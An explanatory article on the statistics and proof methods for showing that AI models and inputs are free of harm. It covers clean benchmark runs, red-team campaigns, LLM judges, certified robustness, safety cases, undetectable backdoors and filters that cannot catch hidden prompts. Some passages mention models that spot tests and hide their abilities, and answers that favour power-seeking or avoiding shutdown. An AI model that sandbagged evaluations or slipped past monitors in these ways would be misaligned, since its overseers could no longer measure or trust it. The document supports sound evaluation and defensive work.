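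The harm rate in these formulas depends on what the grader counts as harm. A grader that also counts borderline answers will produce a higher harm rate, which can move a category above the boundary. Reformatting or averaging the results afterwards can't do this, because it adds no information about the model.

Some of the difficulty comes from the choice of hypotheses, because it is hard to tell a small rate from half that rate. If an acceptable model would never produce the harm, r is zero and the required sample is roughly half as large. Then 299 clean prompts are enough to give a model with a 1% harm rate less than a 5% chance of passing. For a harm rate of one in 1,000, the test still needs about 3,000 prompts.

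Kaur checked eight public test suites against these requirements. Seven have at least 299 items, but the largest has 2,100, short of the required 3,000. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and two of the suites don't measure harmful answers in the usual way (one tests for excessive refusals and the other asks multiple-choice questions). Neither point much affects the broad conclusion that benchmarks of this size can support a clean claim about common harms but are much too small to support one about rare harms.

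Showing that one model is safer than another takes even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, they would have a 23% chance.

### A clean sheet against a single failure

Kaur also asks when a clean run is stronger evidence than a run with exactly one harmful answer. The likelihood ratio of one harmful answer is:

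Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^(n − 1)

The table shows both ratios for 520 prompts when the acceptable rate is half the elevated rate. Ratios below 1 favour the hypothesis that the risk is acceptable.

| Elevated harm rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes | Likelihood ratio of a clean run | Likelihood ratio of one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
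| 1 in 200 | 7.4% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 0.97 | 1.95 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 0.997 | 1.99 |

A clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence when p is about ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)), or about one in 750 for 520 prompts. The clean run is the stronger evidence only when p is higher than this.

This is correct, but it sounds more reassuring than it should. If the riskier model's failure rate is one in 100, it would produce about five harmful answers in 520 prompts, and the acceptable model would produce two or three. A run with only one harmful answer is therefore also evidence that the risk is acceptable, though weaker evidence than a clean run. The riskier model's rate has to be in the narrow range between about one in 750 and one in 375 for a single harmful answer to be evidence of danger and still count for less than a clean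 run.

The comparison also applies only to rates. If the question is whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproduced example nearly settles it. Kaur puts the likelihood ratio at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the finding is a false alarm, so a 5% chance multiplies the odds that the model can produce the output by 20. When the output is rare, a clean run has a ratio close to 1, so it barely changes those odds.

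### Counting a red-team campaign

Skilled red-teamers read each answer and adjust the next prompt, so a hundred prompts from one expert are neither independent nor alike. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. By this count, GAO ran one trial on each chatbot, however many prompts its investigators typed. A developer that reports "10,000 adversarial prompts" from 20 campaigns has 20 trials, and putting 10,000 into the rule of three would make the bound 500 times too low.

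One campaign can still be worth thousands of benchmark prompts. What matters is how often it succeeds against models with elevated risk (q₁) and how often it succeeds against acceptable ones (q₀). An acceptable model may still give a skilled tester something that the grader counts as harmful, so q₀ isn't necessarily zero. If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

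If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a single failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Kaur calculates that a benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to give equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, its failure has a ratio of only 0.67, and five such failures together are slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective campaign. When a campaign breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, its failure is not evidence either way. A reader therefore needs to know a red team's success rate against safe models as well as against unsafe ones.

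To measure q₁, the testers run the same campaign on a positive control, here a model they know has the dangerous ability, and record how often it succeeds. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, so outsiders cannot weigh the null result.

A few controls aren't enough for a precise figure. If a campaign succeeds against nine controls out of ten, the 95% lower bound on its true success rate is about 61%. At that rate, with q₀ still at 10%, a failed campaign would multiply the odds of danger by 0.44 instead of 0.11.

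The rate for acceptable models, q₀, is harder to measure because testers have to know that those models are acceptable. If they can only set an upper limit on q₀, they can use that limit, which will understate the evidence.

The control may also be easier to break than the model under test. A model that recognises the test and hides its ability will make q₁ look too high, and more testing may not fix this. If all of its answers follow from one decision to behave well whenever it suspects a test, a thousand clean answers are evidence of little more than that decision.

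### How much evidence is enough

Kaur derives the target τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one, and let O₀ be the odds that the model is unsafe before the test. Releasing the model makes sense if the expected cost of a wrong release is no higher than the expected cost of a needless delay, which means that the odds after the test must be at most 1/L. Those odds are O₀ multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so the ratio has to be no higher than:

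τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose a regulator thinks a wrong release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay and starts with even odds. The target is then 0.01. Testers would need 915 clean prompts if the elevated harm rate is one in 100, 9,204 if it is one in 1,000, and 92,097 if it is one in 10,000.

The result depends heavily on the starting odds, and the people who choose them may have a stake in it. A developer that starts with odds of 1 to 9 needs only about 4,800 clean prompts at one in 1,000. One that starts with 1 to 100 doesn't need any, because it already believes the model is safe enough to release. The formula doesn't show which developer is right, but it makes their disagreement explicit.

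### Tests designed to show absence

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no effect. If they don't, the effect may be absent, or the study may have been too small to find it. Testers who want to show absence have to reverse the assumption. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi do this for dangerous abilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They assume that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, then test whether it succeeded rarely enough to reject that assumption.

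With no successes, the rule of three applies again. It takes 299 failed attempts to conclude at the 95% level that the success rate is below 1%. If the model succeeds once, the same conclusion takes 473 attempts in total. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims made for them.

They also correct for testing many abilities at once. If a developer tests 20 abilities at the 5% level and all 20 are exactly at their thresholds, the developer will wrongly clear at least one about 64% of the time. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the 20 tests, which roughly doubles the number of clean trials each test needs.

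Testers can save effort by checking results as they come in, but they can't run an ordinary test after every prompt and stop when they like the answer, because each check is another chance to be wrong. The *sequential probability ratio test*, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, avoids this problem by setting two thresholds for the likelihood ratio in advance. Testers update the ratio after each trial and stop when it is low enough to accept the model or high enough to reject it. If the choice is between harm rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, each harmful answer doubles the ratio, and it takes about 1,400 clean prompts to bring it back down. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that this method needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent.

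The saving depends on which two rates the testers compare. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a study of testing for automated driving, criticises one proposed way of setting the second rate as arbitrary, even though the choice strongly affects how much testing a vehicle needs. *agent-risk* (2026) proposes a sequential test for certifying AI agents after a change, with a fixed limit on the chance of certifying one that is too dangerous. This limit holds even if the trials aren't independent, as long as every trial has at least the forbidden chance of harm.

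Developers often want to show that a change made no difference, for example that a compressed model is as good as the original. Showing this requires an *equivalence test*. The tester picks a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter, and claims equivalence only if the data rule out anything larger. At the usual 5% level, the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie inside the margin.

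The choice of test can change whether a null result counts as replicated. *Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a large project that repeated experiments in cancer biology. The project counted a null result as replicated if neither the original study nor the repeat found a significant effect, and 11 of 15 met that standard. Only 4 of the 15 passed an equivalence test with a generous margin, and the other 11 were inconclusive.

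The tester also has to choose the margin before seeing the data. Campbell and Gustafson (2020), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe the extreme case of someone who looks at the confidence interval and then picks a slightly wider margin, which guarantees a finding of equivalence. A margin chosen in advance can still be too wide. Two trials of the blood thinner ximelagatran met the margin their investigators had set beforehand, but advisers to the US drug regulator judged that margin too wide, and the regulator refused approval, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

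AI developers rarely state a margin at all. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found that none had declared one in advance. Singh also shows how a small average difference can hide a lot of change. Two compressed versions of one model scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on 1,000 maths questions, but they disagreed about which questions they got right on 17.7% of them. The number of questions needed depends on this disagreement:

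n ≈ (2.49 × √d / m)²

Here d is the share of questions on which only one of the two versions is right, and m is the margin. The constant gives the test an 80% chance of confirming equivalence if there is no true difference. For a margin of 2 points, this pair needed 2,730 questions.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is an example of a proper test. Gringras registered a 2-point equivalence margin in advance, ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks with and without three kinds of scaffold, and scored 60,112 answers. Two scaffolds lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points, a detectable difference but small enough to count as equivalent. The third, which splits a task among several copies of the model, lowered it by 7.3 points. A finding of equivalence on average doesn't show that any one model is unaffected, because models can change in opposite directions. On a test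 of *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, the third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better.

### Forecasting failures that the test didn't produce

All of these methods record each answer as harmful or harmless, which loses information. In a single trial, a prompt that the model refuses 99 times out of 100 usually looks the same as one it always refuses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the difference by estimating each prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They do this by sampling many answers or, with less computation, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer.

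A harmful answer that is unlikely for any single prompt can become likely over many prompts. If 100,000 users each send a prompt with a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one user gets a harmful answer.

Most of the risk often comes from the few worst prompts, so Jones and colleagues try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a set much larger than the one they tested. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). For many kinds of data, the extreme values follow a Gumbel distribution, in which the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it, so from 1,000 prompts they can estimate the score that only one prompt in 100,000 would exceed.

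To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these prompts and compared them with the actual worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, rising to 86% when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst case among 90,000. They were too low, the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

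Some forecasts missed badly, and the average error across all the settings was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale). Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is much lower than the probability of any useful answer. In a smaller test closer to real use, with sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 on the logarithmic scale).

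The method also worked on behaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. When no instructions in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, their forecasts of the highest probability of that choice were off by 14 percentage points on average, a modest improvement on the simpler method's 18.

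This partly avoids Kaur's boundary, which assumes that each trial gives only a yes or no. A developer can have a clean test and still learn that the worst prompts are getting close to failure. But the extrapolation assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data and that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the model's answers. Their largest extrapolation was about a thousandfold, while a popular chatbot may receive millions of times as many prompts as a typical test contains.

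### Correlated prompts and unreliable graders

The rule of three assumes independent trials, and benchmark prompts usually aren't independent. Writers often produce them from templates, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse its siblings. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the *design effect*:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 25 prompts to a group and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%, so ignoring the correlation makes a clean run look better than it is. Kaur treats this calculation as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the groups for the published figure.

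Kaur finds a real example in the model card for Claude 2, which Anthropic published in 2023. Four of 328 test prompts led to a response that was more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the failure rate per prompt somewhere between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. Nobody outside the company can therefore use the card to calculate the failure rate per response, which is the relevant rate for users.

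Graders make mistakes too. Testers usually have another language model judge the answers, because people can't read them all. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula for the rate that such a judge will report. Put in terms of harm, it is:

Reported rate = (true rate × judge's catch rate) + (harmless share × judge's false-positive rate)

The problem with a clean run is that the judge may have missed harmful answers. If the judge detects only 60% of them, the upper bound for 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 0.96%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled answers, then using those rates to correct the result and its confidence interval.

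A single correction may not suit every model. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which two systems are equally easy to attack, but their measured success rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different mistakes on each system's answers. False alarms can also change which attack looks most effective. In one case in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correcting for the judge's false alarms.

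*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that different language models tend to make the same mistakes when given the same grading instructions, so adding more judges to a majority vote improves accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. The grading method can also affect results more than what is being tested. Gringras calculates that replacing the language model judge with a simple program that looks for refusals would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five findings.

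Testers can measure the weight of a clean result despite these objections, because each one has a known effect on the bound. They can estimate the size of that effect if they record the right data. Even after corrections for correlation and grading, the bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the test.

### What developers would need to report

Kaur proposes a template that a developer would fill in for each model and each kind of harm before using a null result in a safety case. The table groups the template's main entries.

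| What to report | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The kind of harm and the method of testing | Shows what the clean claim is about |
| The unit of trial, with exact numbers of trials and failures | Stops prompts within a campaign from counting as separate trials |
| Answers per prompt, and the correlation within groups of prompts | Shows how much independent information there is |
| The upper bound, with and without an adjustment for correlation | Gives the highest plausible failure rate |
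| The smallest effect of interest, fixed in advance, and the chance of detecting it | Shows whether the test was large enough |
| The evidence threshold, with the costs and prior odds behind it | Lets a reader disagree with the assumptions |
| Success rates on a positive control and on acceptable models | Shows what a failed attack is worth |
| The likelihood ratio and the strongest claim it supports | Keeps the conclusion in line with the evidence |
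| Similarity to real use, and results on reworded prompts and new attacks | Shows how far the result might extend |
| Whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test | Tells the reader when other evidence has to carry the claim |

Most of this takes little work, because a developer already has the counts when it finishes a test. The success rates on controls and acceptable models take extra work, but a reader needs them most to judge a red-team campaign.

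Public reports contain very little of the information needed to weigh a clean result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that developers' disclosures about outside testing vary widely and often omit the methods. Kaur's preliminary review covered nine disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, from the GPT-4 report of 2023 to the Claude Opus 4 system card of May 2025. Across all nine, only one harm rate came with exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between trials, so a reader couldn't calculate a reliable upper bound even for that rate.

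## The view that only proof can certify an input or a model as clean

Passing every test bounds the failure rate for prompts like those tested, but an attacker can search for a prompt unlike them. Some people therefore think only proof can support a claim that an input or a model is clean. They want a *certificate*, a mathematical guarantee that no case within a defined set breaks a stated property. The set can be enormous, because a proof can cover every case without checking each one separately.

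The history of image classifiers offers a good argument for this view. A change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers proposed many defences that held up in their own tests, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that a failed attack on such a defence usually shows only that this particular attack didn't find a weakness. A certificate also rules out attacks that nobody has tried, provided they belong to the set it covers.

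### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues certify images with *randomized smoothing*, which turns any existing classifier into a new, "smoothed" one. It works in four steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to each. Every pixel's brightness shifts by an amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original classifier on the copies and take the most common class as the answer.
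3. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that a noisy copy gets this class.
4. If p is more than a half, convert it into a radius. Otherwise, give no certificate.

The formula for the radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations above the average, that has a share p of a bell curve below it. The smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every image within distance R of the original, where distance is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

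Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the classifier labels 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies as a stop sign. We can be 99.9% confident that the true share is at least 98.9%. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is 2.29, so the radius is 0.5 × 2.29, or about 1.1. An attacker with a budget of 1.0 could turn one black pixel white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 of the 255 brightness levels. The smoothed classifier would still output "stop sign" after either change.

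The method works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies classed as a stop sign can't fall far. If the attacker makes a change of size d, the share can drop no lower than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z standard deviations. In the example, at least 90% of the copies are still classed as a stop sign after a change of 0.5. A majority is guaranteed as long as d is less than R.

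The lower bound in step 3 comes from the same kind of calculation as the rule of three. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, we can't conclude that the true share is 100%, so the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Adding more noise allows larger radii but makes the classifier less accurate. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one smoothed classifier correctly classified 67% of unaltered photographs, and 49% were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 0.5. With four times as much noise, accuracy fell to 44%, and only 12% were both correctly classified and certified to a radius of 3. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

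The certificate shows that the answer is stable, not that it is right or that nobody has altered the image. If an image arrives with a certified radius of 1.1 and an attacker altered it by less than that, the original would have got the same answer, so the attack didn't change the answer. But a bigger alteration could have changed it, and the classifier may have been wrong about the original too.

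### Certified detection

Proof can also guarantee that a monitor will raise an alarm. In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) study *adversarial patches*, such as stickers on a road sign that make a classifier misread it. The attacker can put one square patch of a given size anywhere in an image and fill it with anything, but can't change the rest.

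The HiCert detector masks part of the image, runs the classifier on the rest, and repeats this with the mask in different places until every possible patch has been completely hidden at least once. When the mask hides the whole patch, the image is identical to the clean original under the same mask, so the attacker cannot influence the classifier's output for it.

HiCert raises a warning if any masked copy gets a different label from the whole image, or gets the same label with a confidence below a set threshold. It certifies a clean image if every masked copy gets either the true label or a wrong label with a confidence below the threshold. If an attacker then adds a patch that makes the classifier mislabel a certified image, the copy that hides the patch always triggers a warning. If that copy gets the true label, its label differs from the whole image's. If it gets a wrong label, that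 label either differs from the whole image's or matches it with a confidence below the threshold.

The guarantee covers every harmful patched version of that image, including those that nobody has made yet. A detector that catches 99% of test attacks gives no such guarantee for any image, because an attacker can keep searching until they find an attack it misses. In practice, when Zhou and colleagues attacked an earlier masking method with patches covering about 2% of the image, they succeeded on almost all of the ImageNet images that the method couldn't certify.

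With patches of that size and a threshold of 0.8, the classifier got 82.5% of clean ImageNet images right, and HiCert certified nearly all of these (82.0% of the total). But it raised a warning on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier got right. The earlier method certified 69.3% of the total and raised a warning on 16.0% of the correctly classified images. With a threshold of 0.9, HiCert certifies another 0.4% of images, but its false-alarm rate rises to 83.4%. A detector that warned about every image would certify them all but be useless. Certified detection is a very strong detection claim, but the operator still needs to know the false-alarm rate.

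HiCert's guarantee also depends on testers knowing an image's true label, so certification has to happen before deployment. When a new image raises no warning, the operator knows that the model's label is right if the image is certified or a patched version of a certified one, but can't tell whether it is. The model correctly labeled 97.5% of the clean test images that raised no warning, but that is a measured rate and could be different for other images.

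### Certificates for prompts and conversations

Researchers have been developing certificates of this kind for single prompts to language models since at least 2023. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) delete random parts of the user's text instead of adding noise. They make many copies of the prompt with different parts missing, keep its fixed structure in each, and rely on the combined result. They also train the model to handle the missing text.

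A simplified calculation shows where the guarantee comes from. Suppose a prompt has 100 words and each copy keeps a random 20 of them. If an attacker changes three words, about 51% of the copies contain none of the changed words, so the attack can't affect them. It could affect all of the other 49%, so the certificate holds only if the safe answer would still have a majority after losing those copies.

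Cheng and colleagues report that their defence cut the success rate of one family of automated attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, while the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts. The 1.2% applies only to the attacks they ran. The certificate is a separate guarantee that covers every version of a prompt within a fixed number of changes, but someone who rewrites the whole request can easily exceed that number.

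Conversations are harder to certify because the risk builds up with every turn. Liu, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence*, start with the simplest guarantee. If a model has at least a 95% chance of staying safe in each turn, its guaranteed chance of staying safe throughout is 36% for 20 turns (0.95^20) and 8% for 50. A guarantee of at least 90% holds for only two turns.

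Liu and colleagues get a better figure by sorting conversations into clusters of similar states, then certifying separately that the model stays safe within a cluster and when the conversation moves to another. In one worked example, this doubles the guarantee for 20 turns from 12% to 24%, still far too low to rely on. In tests on six models, the measured safety was always higher than the guarantee. But they estimated some of the quantities the method uses from samples, so the guarantee depends on statistics as well as proof.

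The certificate also covers only attackers who make a few character-level edits to a set of reference messages. Real attackers often use ordinary sentences to steer a conversation towards a harmful subject over several turns. Liu and colleagues tested attacks like this, but their certificate doesn't cover them.

| Certificate | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | Every change to one image below a certain size | Larger changes, and whether the answer was right to begin with |
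| Certified detection (Zhou and colleagues) | Every harmful version of one known image with a patch of a certain size | Other kinds of change, and new images that don't come from a certified one |
| Random deletion (Cheng and colleagues) | Every version of one prompt with up to a certain number of changes | Requests in completely different words |
| Multi-turn certificate (Liu and colleagues) | Conversations in which each message is a few characters away from a reference message | Attacks that work through meaning |

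None of these certificates supports the claim that a model is safe for every input. Certificates about single inputs could support it only if their certified neighbourhoods covered everything a user could send, and nobody has come close to that for a chatbot.

### Proof needs a definition of harm

A more ambitious programme, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues called "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024, would prove claims about an AI system's effects on the world. It has three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish only that the probability of harm is below some limit.

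Proof is appealing because it would directly support a claim that an input or model is clean, without anyone having to guess which attacks to test. It looks most plausible for systems with a narrow job. For example, engineers can specify that a robot arm must never enter a certain area while a person is there, and they know a good deal about how robot arms move.

Critics reply that nobody can write a specification like this for open-ended language. The same paragraph about a toxic chemical may help a safety officer or a poisoner, and how harmful it is depends on what the reader already knows and does next. A formula based only on the text can't capture this, and nobody has the model of human behaviour needed to account for the reader.

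The multi-turn certificate shows how researchers currently get around the problem. Liu and colleagues used a program that searches for common refusal phrases and words from a list of unsafe terms to judge whether an answer was safe. Even a perfect proof about the program's verdicts would not rule out a dangerous answer written in harmless-sounding words. The uncertainty remains, but the proof moves it from the model's behaviour to the definition of harm, which people can at least read and argue about.

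### Faults that no efficient test can find

Even with a perfect definition of "clean", we cannot always confirm that an input or a model is clean. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the input switches on. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company adds a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few insignificant digits in their applications so that they always get the loan. Could the bank detect the backdoor?

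If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, it can't tell whether the model has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient test will find even one input on which it differs from the original. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that secure digital signatures exist. The trigger works like a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the bank has practically no chance of finding it by accident.

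For some simple kinds of model, the company can hide a backdoor even from a bank that inspects all the weights and training data. It runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve certain well-studied mathematical problems, such as problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

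The result is a serious obstacle to certifying a finished model. Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that are robust to small changes in their input. If someone can plant an undetectable backdoor with this method, there is another classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one, even though an attacker with the key can change its answer to any input with a tiny alteration.

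Randomized smoothing has this problem too, although its certificates remain true for a backdoored classifier. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can corrupt the classifier's answers for a chosen input and everything near it. The classifier then gives the same wrong answer for all the noisy copies, and that answer is correctly certified as stable.

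These theorems show that undetectable backdoors can exist, not that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The company in the example controls the whole training process and uses cryptography carefully, whereas many attackers can only *poison* the training data by adding examples with false labels. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in their 2022 paper that poisoning would probably leave statistical traces.

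Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker using labels alone cannot teach a model a trigger rule too complicated for a defender to learn. If the model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can recover it by repeating the training process.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position in the list, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy and the defender recovered it with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers using secret weights, neither the models nor the defender did better than chance. These results are encouraging for a defender who has already collected examples of the trigger, perhaps after an incident, but a claim that a model is clean requires deciding whether it has a backdoor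 at all, and they don't help a defender without examples do that.

### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a similar result for filters that read prompts before a model does. They show that for some language models, there are harmful prompts that no filter running much faster than the model can tell apart from harmless ones. The proof assumes the existence of *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but take a long, fixed amount of computing to solve by any method. The model has enough time to uncover a harmful request hidden in a puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

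This theorem doesn't apply to a filter that is as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues have other versions that cover slower filters, but these require a model that cooperates with the attacker through a secret or public key. They also prove that in some situations no efficient filter can recognise harmful outputs, even if it has more computing power than the model. That result depends on the filter having no direct way to judge how harmful an answer is, so it doesn't apply when harm is obvious from the text.

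Their argument bears on a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues to use a "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without pursuing goals of its own, to check the actions of more dangerous systems. Ball and colleagues object that a weaker checker can't catch everything. If the checker has to be as intelligent as the system it guards, they don't see why anyone would use the untrusted system in the first place. (One possible answer is that judging a plan may be much safer than carrying it out, even if it takes as much intelligence.)

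This result doesn't show that a prompt filter on a normal chatbot is useless. Ball and colleagues accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, and their theorem doesn't predict how often real attacks get past real filters. A company can still measure how often its filter catches jailbreaks written in plain English, but it can't treat a pass as proof that the prompt is harmless to every model. It would need another reason to believe its own model doesn't respond to hidden requests.

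### Cleaning without a verdict

One way around some of these results is to remove the fault without finding out whether it is there. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands. You can't see germs, but washing removes any that are there and does no harm if there are none.

They illustrate it with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, wrapping round to zero at some limit. The program gives wrong answers for 15% of its inputs, and nobody knows which. To add x and y safely, the user picks a random number u, runs the program to get x + u and y − u, then runs it again to add the two results. The u cancels out, so the answer should be x + y. Each of the three inputs looks random, so the chance that the program gets any of them wrong is at most about 45%. If the user repeats this with different values of u, the most common answer will almost certainly be right.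 If an attacker had corrupted the program's answer for one particular sum, it would make no difference, because the program would almost never be given that sum.

Randomized smoothing queries the model only on inputs close to the original, which a malicious trainer can corrupt together. This method instead queries it on inputs from across the range, and the trainer can't corrupt most of those without making the model obviously inaccurate. The cleaned model then behaves essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. That supports the claim that the output is clean without establishing whether the model that produced it is.

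This works only for some tasks. It works for addition because we can get the answer to one sum from the answers to others. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions, such as small decision trees. There is no known equivalent for deciding whether a chatbot's reply is harmful.

In practice, engineers usually scan a model for backdoors and repair whatever they find, so they need to know what happens when the model is clean. Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, test this for LoRAcle, a scanner for image classifiers. LoRAcle trains a small add-on towards each class in turn and measures how far the model's weights have to move. A backdoor creates a shortcut to one class, so that class should need an unusually small change. LoRAcle measures this change in two ways and flags the model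 when both measurements point to the same class.

Arazzi and Nocera ran it on 48 clean models and got 12 false alarms, a rate of 25%. Ten came from the 24 models with only ten classes, and two from the 24 models with many more. The repairs that followed did little harm, lowering accuracy by 2.7 percentage points on average and 4.7 at most. Two older methods that remove backdoors thoroughly lowered clean models' accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average when applied to every model without scanning first. Treating every model as infected is sensible only if the treatment does almost no harm.

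We can also calculate how much a pass, meaning no alarm, lowers the odds of a backdoor. The two measurements agreed on about 70% of 89 backdoored models in which the attacker had poisoned a fifth of the training data. If agreement counts as an alarm for both groups of models, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 0.30/0.75, or 0.4, so a pass cuts the odds of a backdoor by a factor of only two and a half. When the attacker poisoned just 1% of the data, a pass from this scanner was almost no evidence that a model was clean. In a set of ten-class models poisoned at that level, the measurements agreed on 46%, compared with false alarms on 42% of the clean ten-class models.

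## The view that absence must be argued in a safety case

Nobody can yet prove that a chatbot is harmless, and a clean test result covers only prompts like those tested, but a developer still has to decide whether to release the model. On this view, the developer should have to argue for the clean claim in writing, combining many partial results and explaining why together they make the danger unlikely enough. No single test would suffice, because each leaves open questions that only other evidence can answer.

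Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft for decades. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts from a main claim, such as "this model won't cause a catastrophe through its own actions". The writer splits it into smaller claims, argues that these would together make the main one true, and supports each with evidence. Critics then look for *defeaters*, reasons why a step could fail even though the evidence is accurate. If a red team found no successful attacks, one defeater might be that real attackers are more skilled. The writer must then answer the defeater, find more evidence, or settle for a weaker claim.

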